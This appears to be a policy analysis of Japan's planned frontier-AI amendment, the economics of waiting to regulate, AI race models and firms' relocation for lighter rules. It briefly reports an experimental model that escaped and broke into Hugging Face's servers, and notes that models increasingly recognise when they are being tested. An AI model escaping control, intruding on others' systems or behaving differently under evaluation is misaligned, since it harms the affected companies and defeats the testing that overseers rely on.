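The duties would apply only to providers whose AI could play a central part in causing serious harm and whose services are used to a certain extent in Japan. Providers that meet both criteria would be covered even if they and their servers are abroad. Ordinary users would have no new duties. The drafters were also reluctant to burden companies that merely build someone else's model into their products, because the model's supplier is better placed to make it safe.

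The capability criterion still has no number or test. The working group's papers compare the first movers' thresholds, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the laws of California and other American states. At the first meeting, a member objected that the compute needed for a given capability would fall over time, so Japan should also measure what models can do. The objection is a good one, because a fixed threshold will miss an equally dangerous model if engineers learn to build it with a tenth of the compute.

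But measuring capability has drawbacks too. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but dangerous abilities usually show up only when someone tests the model. Companies also want to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and members of the working group worried that uncertainty would make firms timid. Japan could use compute as a first filter and capability tests for the final decision, though the drafters have not said whether they will.

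### What a company would have to do

The outline of 18 November has five parts: a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, state powers to recommend and order, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, later gave examples of the safety measures. According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kyodo's report, providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or building biological weapons, and prevent it from unintentionally breaking into other companies' servers. The second example sounds very much like the incident involving OpenAI's escaped model and Hugging Face.

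Suppose again that criminals use a frontier model sold in Japan to break into a hospital. Under the 2025 Act, the government can ask the developer for its test results but cannot force it to answer. Under the planned amendment, the developer would have to report serious harm without being asked, and the government could demand further information and penalize a refusal. If officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would first recommend changes. They could then order the changes if the developer ignored the recommendation, and penalize it if it defied the order.

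The drafters call these penalties "indirect" because the law would punish a developer for refusing to report or to fix poor safeguards when told to, not for the poor safeguards themselves. An earlier Kyodo report, which IT之家 summarised on 12 November, described the target as malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem with the government.

Indirect penalties suit a field in which nobody can specify all the right safeguards in advance, and they avoid punishing developers for honest mistakes with new kinds of risk. But they do little to deter carelessness before the first accident. A developer could neglect its safeguards until the government noticed, fix them on request and pay nothing. That may be tolerable when the harm is a series of small break-ins, but it is a poor way to prevent a biological attack.

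The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also mentions on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and the public naming of companies that do not comply. Neither the outline of 18 November nor Jiji Press's report of 27 November contains any amounts, so the figures for fines and prison should count as unconfirmed.

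| | EU AI Act | California's S.B. 53 | Japan's planned amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Highly capable models, criteria undecided |
| What leads to a penalty | Breaking the duties | Breaking the duties | Refusing to report or defying the state |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million | 100 million yen (unconfirmed) |

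If the reported fine is correct, it would hardly affect a leading developer. The EU's fixed amount of €15 million is more than twenty times as large, and 3% of turnover is far more than that for the biggest companies. A prison term might matter more, at least to managers who live in Japan. Public naming could also have more effect than the fine, since customers everywhere would learn that the Japanese government had found a model unsafe.

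The government needs technical expertise to judge a developer's safeguards. Faisal reports that AISI would assess how capable a system is and whether its safeguards are adequate, but the drafters had left the extent of its new role open. If AISI lacks the staff to test frontier models, officials may have the legal power to order changes but not know which ones are needed. The July plan's promise to hire more experts therefore matters about as much as the wording of the bill.

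### Gaps in the design

Under the outline, the new duties would apply to companies that provide AI as a service with a certain amount of use in Japan, which leaves a gap in the coverage of development. The duties might not cover a company that trained a dangerous model in Osaka but offered it only to customers abroad. They also might not cover a company that was still testing a model internally, even though OpenAI's model was experimental when it escaped. Members had pointed out at the first meeting that no law covered the experimental stage. They also listed the question of how to regulate research, development and services separately, so the final bill may still address the gap.

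Models with public weights are another difficulty. Once people can download and run a model themselves, there may be no provider for the government to give orders to, and members noted that even the developer may be unknown. Japan's government also has an interest in these models, because the July plan aims to make the country a hub for trustworthy AI, including models with public weights.

The duties would be hardest to enforce against foreign companies. The drafters wrote that widely used foreign services should "naturally" be covered, and Faisal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek as likely examples. The first three sent representatives to the working group and have reason to care about the Japanese market. A developer with no office, staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order and the fine that followed. The government would then have to persuade another state to help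 or try to block the service, and the outline gives it no stated power to do either.

### What the companies asked for

The working group questioned six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office kept the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI private. 日本時事新聞 describes three of the published submissions, which show how much companies still disagree.

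Anthropic went furthest in supporting the law. It told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and it backed clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models only. It would accept binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted one evaluation and one report to count in every country, and its reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty.

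Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties on companies before they release a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit Japan's existing system for cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted the same safety standards for all companies, regardless of their size, their home country or whether they publish their models' weights.

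SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company that builds Japanese language models, was mainly concerned about fairness and trade secrets. It argued that a law that did not reach foreign providers would put most of the cost on companies that comply in Japan. It asked for rules that apply the same way wherever a provider or its servers are.

All three companies have an interest in their proposals. A single report for all countries would save Anthropic money, and SB Intuitions competes with the foreign providers it wants the law to reach. Google's limit on incident reports would harm safety the most, because near misses are often the most useful warnings. If a model escaped from a laboratory abroad and an engineer stopped it before it reached a Japanese network, the Japanese government might never hear about it.

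The drafters accepted much of what the companies wanted, including alignment with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, no duplicate reports and coverage of foreign services. They were less accommodating on early warnings, because they thought the government must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. However, companies' duty to report on their own initiative covers only harm that has already happened, so officials would have to learn of a near miss before they could ask about it.

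### Did waiting produce a better law?

There is a reasonable case that waiting helped Japan. By the autumn of 2026, it could compare two sets of foreign rules and borrow from both. It had heard from companies that already follow such rules, one of which wanted binding duties. It also had evidence from its own inquiries that voluntary cooperation was unreliable. The result is a narrow proposal that leaves most of the AI industry alone. A law written in 2024 might well have relied on compute alone, without the capability tests that a member of the working group suggested in October.

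The wait also lowered companies' cost of complying with a Japanese law. A developer that already writes safety reports for the EU and California can reuse much of that work in Japan if the rules are similar enough. A second mover can reinforce the first movers' rules this way, since each additional country that requires roughly the same report makes it harder for a developer to treat the requirement as peculiar to one place.

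The other, less flattering reading is that Japan was slow to act. The November 2026 outline came two years and nine months after the February 2024 draft, which already proposed binding rules for frontier models alone. Three of the people who proposed those rules then are working on them now. It was predictable that some companies would ignore requests that carried no penalties. The drafters still haven't settled the hardest question, which is how capable a model must be before the duties apply.

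The timing also fits a response to events better than a plan to learn. The Act had been fully in force only since September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, and the government still mentioned only a review in its July 2026 plan. The working group had a draft with penalties within two weeks of its first meeting, after a year of growing alarm about AI and cyberattacks. If the attacks had been milder, Japan might still be refining its guidelines.

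The second reading probably better explains why Japan acted when it did, and the first explains some of the details of the bill. It is harder to say how much harm the delay did. An earlier Japanese law would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began with an experimental model at an American company. Models were also less dangerous for most of 2024 and 2025 than they are now, so waiting carried fairly little risk at first but has become riskier since.

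Japan's government can still only ask for information and has no legal right to an answer, a right the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Jiji Press reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. Faisal expects it to be submitted in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January.

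## When does waiting to regulate make sense, and who bears the risk?

Japan's delay gave its government better information but left the country without enforceable rules for frontier AI for almost three years. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off for decades, mostly in work on pollution and climate change. Their results give some support to waiting, but under conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. The standard analysis also assumes that whoever decides to wait will suffer if the decision turns out badly, which is mostly untrue for a small country.

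### The case for delay

Early rules rest on poor information and can quickly go out of date, as compute thresholds can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to those risks.

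Rules are also hard to repeal. Officials build careers around them, and companies that have already paid to comply may want newcomers to pay too. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, gives political inflexibility and unrecoverable costs as reasons for laxer environmental policy than would otherwise be best. AI law may be easier to correct than this suggests, since the EU has already postponed part of its AI Act.

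A follower can also copy what works, as Japan's drafters did with European and Californian rules. But successful safety rules are hard to learn from, because when they work, nothing happens. If European rules prevent an attack, an official in Singapore may conclude that there was never any danger.

Some critics go further and oppose any current rules against catastrophic risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because the benefits of AI are concrete and the dangers speculative. The usual reply comes from environmental law, where the Rio Declaration holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. But which measures are cost-effective depends partly on what a government could learn by waiting.

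### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. As the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates it, nobody knows enough about a technology's harmful effects early in its life to regulate them well. The effects become visible only once people have built the technology into products, businesses and habits, and by then it is hard to change.

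Second movers tend to emphasise the knowledge half of the dilemma, but the control half applies to them too. A government that invites data centres, subsidises AI in every office and pays for a national model is creating the interests that will later oppose a strict law.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, although this flexibility usually means giving something up. His advice applies to laws as well as technology. A law with an expiry date is easier to correct than a permanent one, and a model that runs only on a company's servers is easier to correct than one whose weights anyone can download.

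### The option value of waiting

Economists use "option value" to mean the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, identified two kinds of irreversibility with opposite implications for when to regulate. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. Pollution that never goes away is a reason to act early, even when the rule would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

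In Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting a rule commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting slightly longer adds only a little pollution. The size of the effect depends on how permanent the damage is. In one numerical case, the government should act once pollution reaches 6.7 million tons if it never decays, but only at 13.1 million tons if 2% of it disappears each year. These results assume that none of a rule's cost can be recovered, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme.

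That assumption fits frontier AI poorly. Most of the cost of a frontier law is salaries for people who test models and write reports, which a company can stop paying when the law ends. But the damage may be permanent, since nobody can recall copied model weights or an engineered virus. For such cases, Pindyck cites an earlier result by the economist Charles Kolstad that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if a policy has no unrecoverable costs and the pollution is permanent.

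A government that waits to regulate lets the technology go ahead, whereas in much of the economic work on AI, "waiting" means holding the technology back while society learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a productive new technology sector by sector. The technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The best path is to adopt slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. With a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and half of the sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because a more capable technology also does more damage. The inputs are rough guesses, but in this model the option value comes from delaying adoption rather than delaying regulation.

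Governments learn something by letting development continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which they understand it better as time passes. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. They recommend that the regulator cap how fast the technology may grow and adjust the cap as evidence comes in, which preserves the option of stopping later.

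They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That counts in favour of governments that waited in 2023. However, their paper is dated 2 June 2026, before OpenAI's experimental model broke into Hugging Face that summer.

### A worked example

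This two-period example illustrates the trade-off, and its numbers are not estimates. A safety rule costs 1 in each period and is permanent once made. With probability *p*, the technology is dangerous and causes harm of 9 in each period without the rule. The rule prevents all of this harm. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

Regulating now costs 2 whether or not the technology is dangerous. Waiting carries an expected harm to the world of 9*p* in the first period, where *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous. If it proves dangerous, the government adopts the rule for the second period, which adds an expected cost of *p*. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 10*p*, so regulating now is better for the world if *p* is above 0.2.

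The option value is the difference this second chance makes. If the choice were now or never, the government would compare a cost of 2 with an expected harm of 18*p* and regulate whenever *p* was above 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose *p* is 0.15. The expected cost is then 2 if the government regulates now, 2.7 if it never regulates, and 1.5 if it waits. The government is right to wait, even though regulating now would be better than never regulating.

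If the government can repeal the rule after one period, acting now costs 1 for the first period and another 1 for the second only if the technology is dangerous, for an expected total of 1 + *p*. The threshold for acting now falls from 0.2 back to 1/9. At *p* = 0.15, acting now has an expected cost of 1.15 and is better than waiting. So the difficulty of repealing laws is partly an argument for expiry dates, and a government that cites that difficulty as a reason to wait should explain why it can't write an expiry date into the law.

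So far the government has counted all the harm, wherever it falls. A government that counts only a fifth of it counts 1.8 per period. Its expected loss from waiting is 1.8*p* + *p*, or 2.8*p*, so it waits unless *p* is above about 0.71. At *p* = 0.5, waiting reduces its expected loss by 0.6 but adds 3.6 in expected harm to the rest of the world.

A state that counts only a tenth of the harm values it at 0.9 per period, which is less than the cost of the rule, so it never regulates, even when it is certain that the technology is dangerous.

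| Who decides | Cost of acting now | Cost of not acting now | Acts now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, permanent rule | 2 | 10*p* | 0.2 |
| World, rule it can repeal | 1 + *p* | 10*p* | 0.11 |
| State counting a fifth of the harm | 2 | 2.8*p* | 0.71 |
| State counting a tenth of the harm | 2 | 1.8*p* | Never |

Only one of the last two states would act on evidence, but they look the same from outside for a long time because both say they are waiting for it.

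### Who bears the risk

In this example, a state will regulate only if it counts more than a ninth of the worldwide harm. Japan has about 1.5% of the world's population and Singapore less than 0.1%. If harm from frontier AI fell evenly on everyone and governments cared only about their own people, neither country would regulate.

Real governments are not quite so selfish, and harm is not evenly spread. Cyberattacks on Japanese companies and hospitals are a domestic problem for Japan, which may be why they prompted its government to act when more general warnings had not. By contrast, every government has a stake in preventing a worldwide disaster, but each would rather let another do the work.

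Regulating can cost a follower much less. Suppose a state can copy an existing law and accept reports that companies already write for the EU, which halves its cost to 0.5 per period. For the state that counts a fifth of the harm, the threshold for acting falls from a *p* of 0.71 to about 0.43. The state that counts a tenth, which would never have regulated at the original cost, now acts above 0.71. First movers can therefore get other countries to regulate by making their own rules easy to copy, without persuading those countries to care more about foreigners.

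Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that when every country drops safety rules to get ahead, they all become more vulnerable. Any lead is brief because capabilities spread quickly, and Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The paper's main cases are the United States and China, but a smaller country faces the same temptation to deregulate. It keeps most of the jobs and investment that light rules attract, while other countries bear most of the risk.

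### What the example leaves out

The second period offers a fresh start, which would be impossible if the harm were irreversible. Suppose there is an even chance that the harm from a dangerous technology continues after the first period whatever the government does. The expected loss from waiting is then 14*p*, and the threshold for acting now falls from 0.2 to 0.14. If the harm always continues, the threshold is 0.11, the same as if the choice had been now or never. The size of the harm matters even more. If the harm is 99 per period instead of 9, the world should act once *p* is above 0.02.

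*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, notes that waiting counts as an option only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later. A government that waits to regulate frontier AI can't be sure the loss will be limited. But it can prepare for a real decision by saying in advance what evidence would make it act and by training people to judge that evidence. According to the paper, a company can also learn about its own organisation by running a small trial, which it can't do by only waiting. For a government, the equivalent would be to test models and run a voluntary reporting scheme before passing a law.

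The example also assumes that the rule stops all of the worldwide harm, and small countries' best argument for waiting is that their rules would not. If a country's rule stops only a fifth of that harm, because the rest comes from models built and sold elsewhere, then even a government that cares equally about everyone should wait until *p* is above 0.71. The rule stops even less if developers can move away. But this argument applies only to danger from abroad, not from a country's own laboratories and data centres, and a country with very few developers also loses very little by regulating them.

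The case for waiting also depends on how quickly the government learns. The example assumes that one period of waiting settles the question. If the government learns nothing in that period, waiting only adds harm, and the threshold for acting now falls to 0.11. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy: waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when learning is slow and dangerous tipping points are close.

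Frontier AI looks more like the second case. A law takes a year or more to pass, and by then the models it was meant for may be obsolete. Evidence may even get harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

One respectable argument for waiting is that AI progresses so fast that lessons from today's models may not apply to future ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when developers should pause for safety research. Postponing the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and findings from an earlier pause would have lost their value. Even then, the protection may come too late, or the models may already be so capable that pausing is too dangerous.

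### Safety in a race

The two-period example has one decision-maker at a time. In practice, developers and governments watch each other, and a rival's choices change what is worth doing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race, with four assumptions:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
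- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

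Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team wins with probability 1/*n*, and if it wins, the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

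If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. It will do this only if it values its own risky success more than the leader's success, which it values at *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. The two values are equal when *s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *Δ*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster.

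With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster. The inputs are arbitrary, so only the pattern matters.

| Teams | Full enmity, capabilities unknown | Full enmity, capabilities public | Half enmity, capabilities unknown | Half enmity, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough not to need shortcuts.

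The 2013 result about information counts against laws that make developers publish what their models can do. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a new model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing how fast to advance. The second set-up is closer to today's industry, so the 2013 result is a weak argument against disclosure.

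Unlike the 2013 model, which has no regulator or fines, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a chance that someone catches an unsafe developer, and models when outside rules would help. If the prize is close and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, rules help only when an unsafe developer's risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful out of self-interest. Below it, speed is better overall in the model, because everyone gets the benefits sooner and the risk is small. But in the main version only the developer bears the risk, and in the extended version only the racers share it. If outsiders could be hurt too, rules would be worth having at much lower levels of risk.

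In these models, a country matters only if it changes the race. A close rival puts pressure on the leading developer to compromise on safety, but a national AI model years behind the leaders, as Israel's would probably be, does not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support, since players made more unsafe choices when they were behind, although the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game. A second mover would therefore do the most damage if a leading developer, or enough of its researchers, moved there and turned a comfortable lead into a close race.

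## Do AI companies and researchers move to places with lighter rules?

Light rules have not yet brought a leading frontier developer to Israel, Singapore, Japan or the UAE. AI companies and researchers do move, sometimes within weeks, but mostly for money, customers, computing power or physical safety. Regulation has more influence on where a company registers and releases its products. The rules companies have tried to avoid were rarely about frontier safety.

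### Four kinds of move

A company can move its legal headquarters, training runs, product launches or people without moving the others. For example, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic assessment of possible copyright reforms, reports that British firms and employees help develop frontier models, but that officials knew of no frontier training in British data centres.

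| What moves | What the move takes | Rules it can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Legal headquarters | Paperwork and a few staff | Rules based on a company's nationality, such as investment controls |
| Training runs | Chips, electricity and a large data centre | Rules based on where training happens, such as copyright |
| Product launches | A decision not to sell somewhere | Rules based on where customers are, such as the EU's AI Act |
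| People | Visas, pay and willing families | Limits on what a laboratory may do at its old site |

Moving training runs or researchers affects frontier safety most. A new host may be unable to inspect a dangerous training run, and experienced researchers can help a distant rival catch up. Withholding a product from some customers matters less, because the model still exists. Moving a headquarters matters least, because the same engineers can continue the same work.

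### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect?

Two theories make opposite predictions about strict rules. In a race to the bottom, companies threaten to leave, governments weaken their rules to keep them, and other governments weaken theirs in response. This can happen even if no company moves.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the opposite pattern the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it may follow them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be competent, and its rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and the company must find it hard to split its product by region.

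Frontier AI meets the first four conditions fairly well, although the EU's evaluation unit is small. The last condition holds for some duties but not others. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer would want to train a separate, safer one for Europe. Safeguards built into the model and tests of what it can do will therefore tend to benefit customers everywhere. But a developer can easily vary its release dates, content filters and product features from country to country.

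In 2024, Meta cancelled the European release of a new Llama model and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The UK government cites this as a warning, but adds that developers have not withdrawn models in response to the EU's transparency requirements. The government expects the European and Californian transparency rules to cover a large share of multinational AI companies and perhaps to spread worldwide.

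The theories of the Brussels effect and the race to the bottom can both be right, because the first is mostly about products and the second is mostly about where companies work. A developer could train a model in Abu Dhabi and still meet every European requirement before selling it in Paris. It could escape the EU's rules only by giving up its European customers. Those rules would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use or sells only in places with light rules.

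Second movers gain from the Brussels effect without doing anything. If European rules make a developer test its model more thoroughly, users in Singapore get a safer model too, although Singapore's government gets no right to see the results. This is one reason a second mover may feel little urgency to adopt its own rules. European rules also reduce the risk that developers will leave if a second mover adopts similar rules later. The UK government notes that whether developers would leave a country over disclosure rules depends partly on whether other major markets have the same ones.

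### What happened when countries regulated pollution

Economists have much better data on factories than on AI laboratories. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with weaker rules. For carbon dioxide, economists measure this effect as leakage.

Branger and Quirion's 2014 review combined 310 estimates of leakage from 25 studies, mostly based on economic models. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. At that average, if a country's climate policy cut its own emissions by 100 tons, emissions abroad would rise by about 14 tons, for a net cut of 86 tons. When the models included a charge on the carbon content of imports, average leakage fell to 6%. The EU's AI Act works a little like such a charge because it applies to models sold in Europe, wherever they come from.

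Studies of how companies actually responded to environmental rules have found either no effect or modest ones. Rema Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals found that firms subject to tighter clean-air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But these firms did not favour developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market caused leakage in European manufacturing. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that also found generally small effects on competitiveness.

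These numbers are a reason to doubt that strict rules simply move an industry abroad, but they can't be applied directly to AI. The EU gave its heavy industries many free carbon permits, partly to stop them from leaving, and permit prices were low for much of the period studied. Factories are also tied to ports, suppliers and customers. A software company can move more easily, though a frontier laboratory still depends on huge data centres.

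There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. Average leakage of 14% is a useful description when thousands of plants each have a small incentive to move. With perhaps half a dozen leading developers, leakage is more likely to stay at zero for years and then jump when one company moves.

Some leakage happens without any company moving. If one group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, a strict rule that reduced demand for AI chips in California might make them cheaper for developers elsewhere, who could then buy more.

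### Copyright as a test

Copyright law offers the closest thing to a natural experiment on where developers train their models. Training involves copying large amounts of text and images, much of it copyrighted, and a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its borders. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, points out that a developer could therefore train a model in a country that allows the copying, then sell it in one where the same copying would have been illegal.

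Three of the four second movers offered such a place early:

- **Japan** has had a broad exception since 2019. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the work itself, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.
- **Singapore** added an exception for computational data analysis in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021. The developer must have had lawful access to the work.
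- **Israel** relied on its existing fair-use law. A Justice Ministry opinion of December 2022 concluded that this law generally permits training, which reassured developers but does not bind the courts.

Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions for AI training that cover commercial use, which puts their rules among the most liberal in the world, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Training and Copyright Infringement*. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. CEPA's *AI Boom or Copyright Doom* attributes the Asian reforms to the hope that AI would raise productivity as populations shrink, so attracting foreign laboratories was not the main goal. Still, a developer that cared a great deal about copyright could have moved to Japan or Singapore.

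None of the leading developers took up the offer. Rättzén had seen no relocation of this kind by autumn 2024, even though training data and the people and computers that process it "can be relocated almost anywhere with little difficulty". In March 2026, when Japan's exception was seven years old, the UK government said that most frontier training still took place in jurisdictions such as the United States.

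The result is weaker evidence against the theory of regulatory arbitrage than it looks, because American developers already thought they were allowed to train on copyrighted work at home. They argue that fair use covers training, so moving to Japan would have given them some legal certainty but no new freedom. OpenAI once warned the US patent office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints". That warning is untested because the United States never put up clear barriers.

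The legal gap between countries is also narrower than a list of exceptions suggests. *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025) surveys countries including Israel, Japan, Singapore and the UAE and finds a "race to the middle", in which different legal traditions converge on allowing some training without permission. Even the most liberal exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) have limits, as the title of The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) suggests. American courts have dealt most harshly with the use of pirated books, and Singapore's exception would not help a developer who used them, because it requires lawful access. Copyright owners are also pressing the Japanese and Singaporean governments to encourage paid licences.

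The EU has tried to close this loophole. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out, wherever it trained the model. Rättzén criticises this for stretching copyright's territorial limits, which could leave developers facing conflicting laws for the same training run. But the rule removes much of the benefit of training in Japan for developers with European customers.

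Cost is another part of the explanation. The UK government puts the worldwide market for AI training data at about 1% of global AI investment in 2024, and lists research staff, hardware and energy as the main costs of training. The 1% figure covers what developers paid for data, which is less than they would owe if they needed a licence for everything. Still, it suggests why a company would choose a site based first on access to chips and electricity.

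Singapore shows that flexible copyright law cannot make up for a shortage of land and power. Oxford Economics' *Copyright, AI Training and the Economics of Innovation* rates Singapore's copyright rules as the clearest and most flexible of seven economies, and also praises its research, infrastructure and investment. But the country is a small, densely built island, and it stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they needed so much power and land.

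Britain's experience only loosely fits the other half of the theory, that strict rules drive training away. Its companies' share of notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright law effectively prevents the training of large general-purpose models in Britain, but it also blames the supply of computing power and the price of energy. Differences in copyright law can't explain why the training happens in the United States rather than in Japan or Singapore, where the law is clearer.

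A light rule is therefore not enough to attract frontier training to a country that lacks chips, power and engineers. The copyright record is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States became strict and a second mover had plenty of all three.

### Manus: a move that China reversed

In 2025 the AI company Manus moved to Singapore because of government rules, though not safety rules. Manus makes an AI agent that can code an app, do market research or prepare a budget. It is not a frontier developer, since its agent ran on other companies' models when it launched in March 2025.

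Manus had Chinese founders and offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reports that its Singapore parent company was registered in August 2023. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million, and the US Treasury began to review the deal. By early July Manus had moved its headquarters and more than 40 core technical staff to Singapore and was laying off much of its Chinese workforce, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. It also closed its Chinese offices and blocked users in China, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026).

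The timing suggests that Manus moved from China to Singapore mainly because of American investment controls. US rules largely bar American investment in Chinese AI (Fortune, 2026). According to UTS (2026), an Australian university, investors feared such scrutiny, and the founders also wanted to sell the company for billions. They therefore put a Cayman Islands holding company at the top and shifted control of the business from China to Singapore. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* gives another explanation, that Manus wanted to escape tightening Chinese regulation and geopolitical risk. Manus never publicly explained its decision, and it may well have had both reasons.

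Neither explanation has much to do with Singapore's lack of a frontier AI law. Singapore offered Manus access to foreign capital, a neutral reputation and quick visas. Chinese companies use Singapore this way so often that the practice is called "Singapore-washing".

In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the AI startup Manus for about $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, and two of Manus's founders were reportedly unable to leave the country during it. On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, Associated Press). Meta replied that the deal had fully complied with the law.

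The agency gave no detailed reasons. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, infers four concerns:

- where the technology came from, including who built it and with what data
- who would control the technical core after Meta had absorbed it
- the loss of founders and engineers, who carry much of the knowledge in their heads
- regulatory arbitrage, in which a foreign address hides a company's continuing dependence on Chinese research

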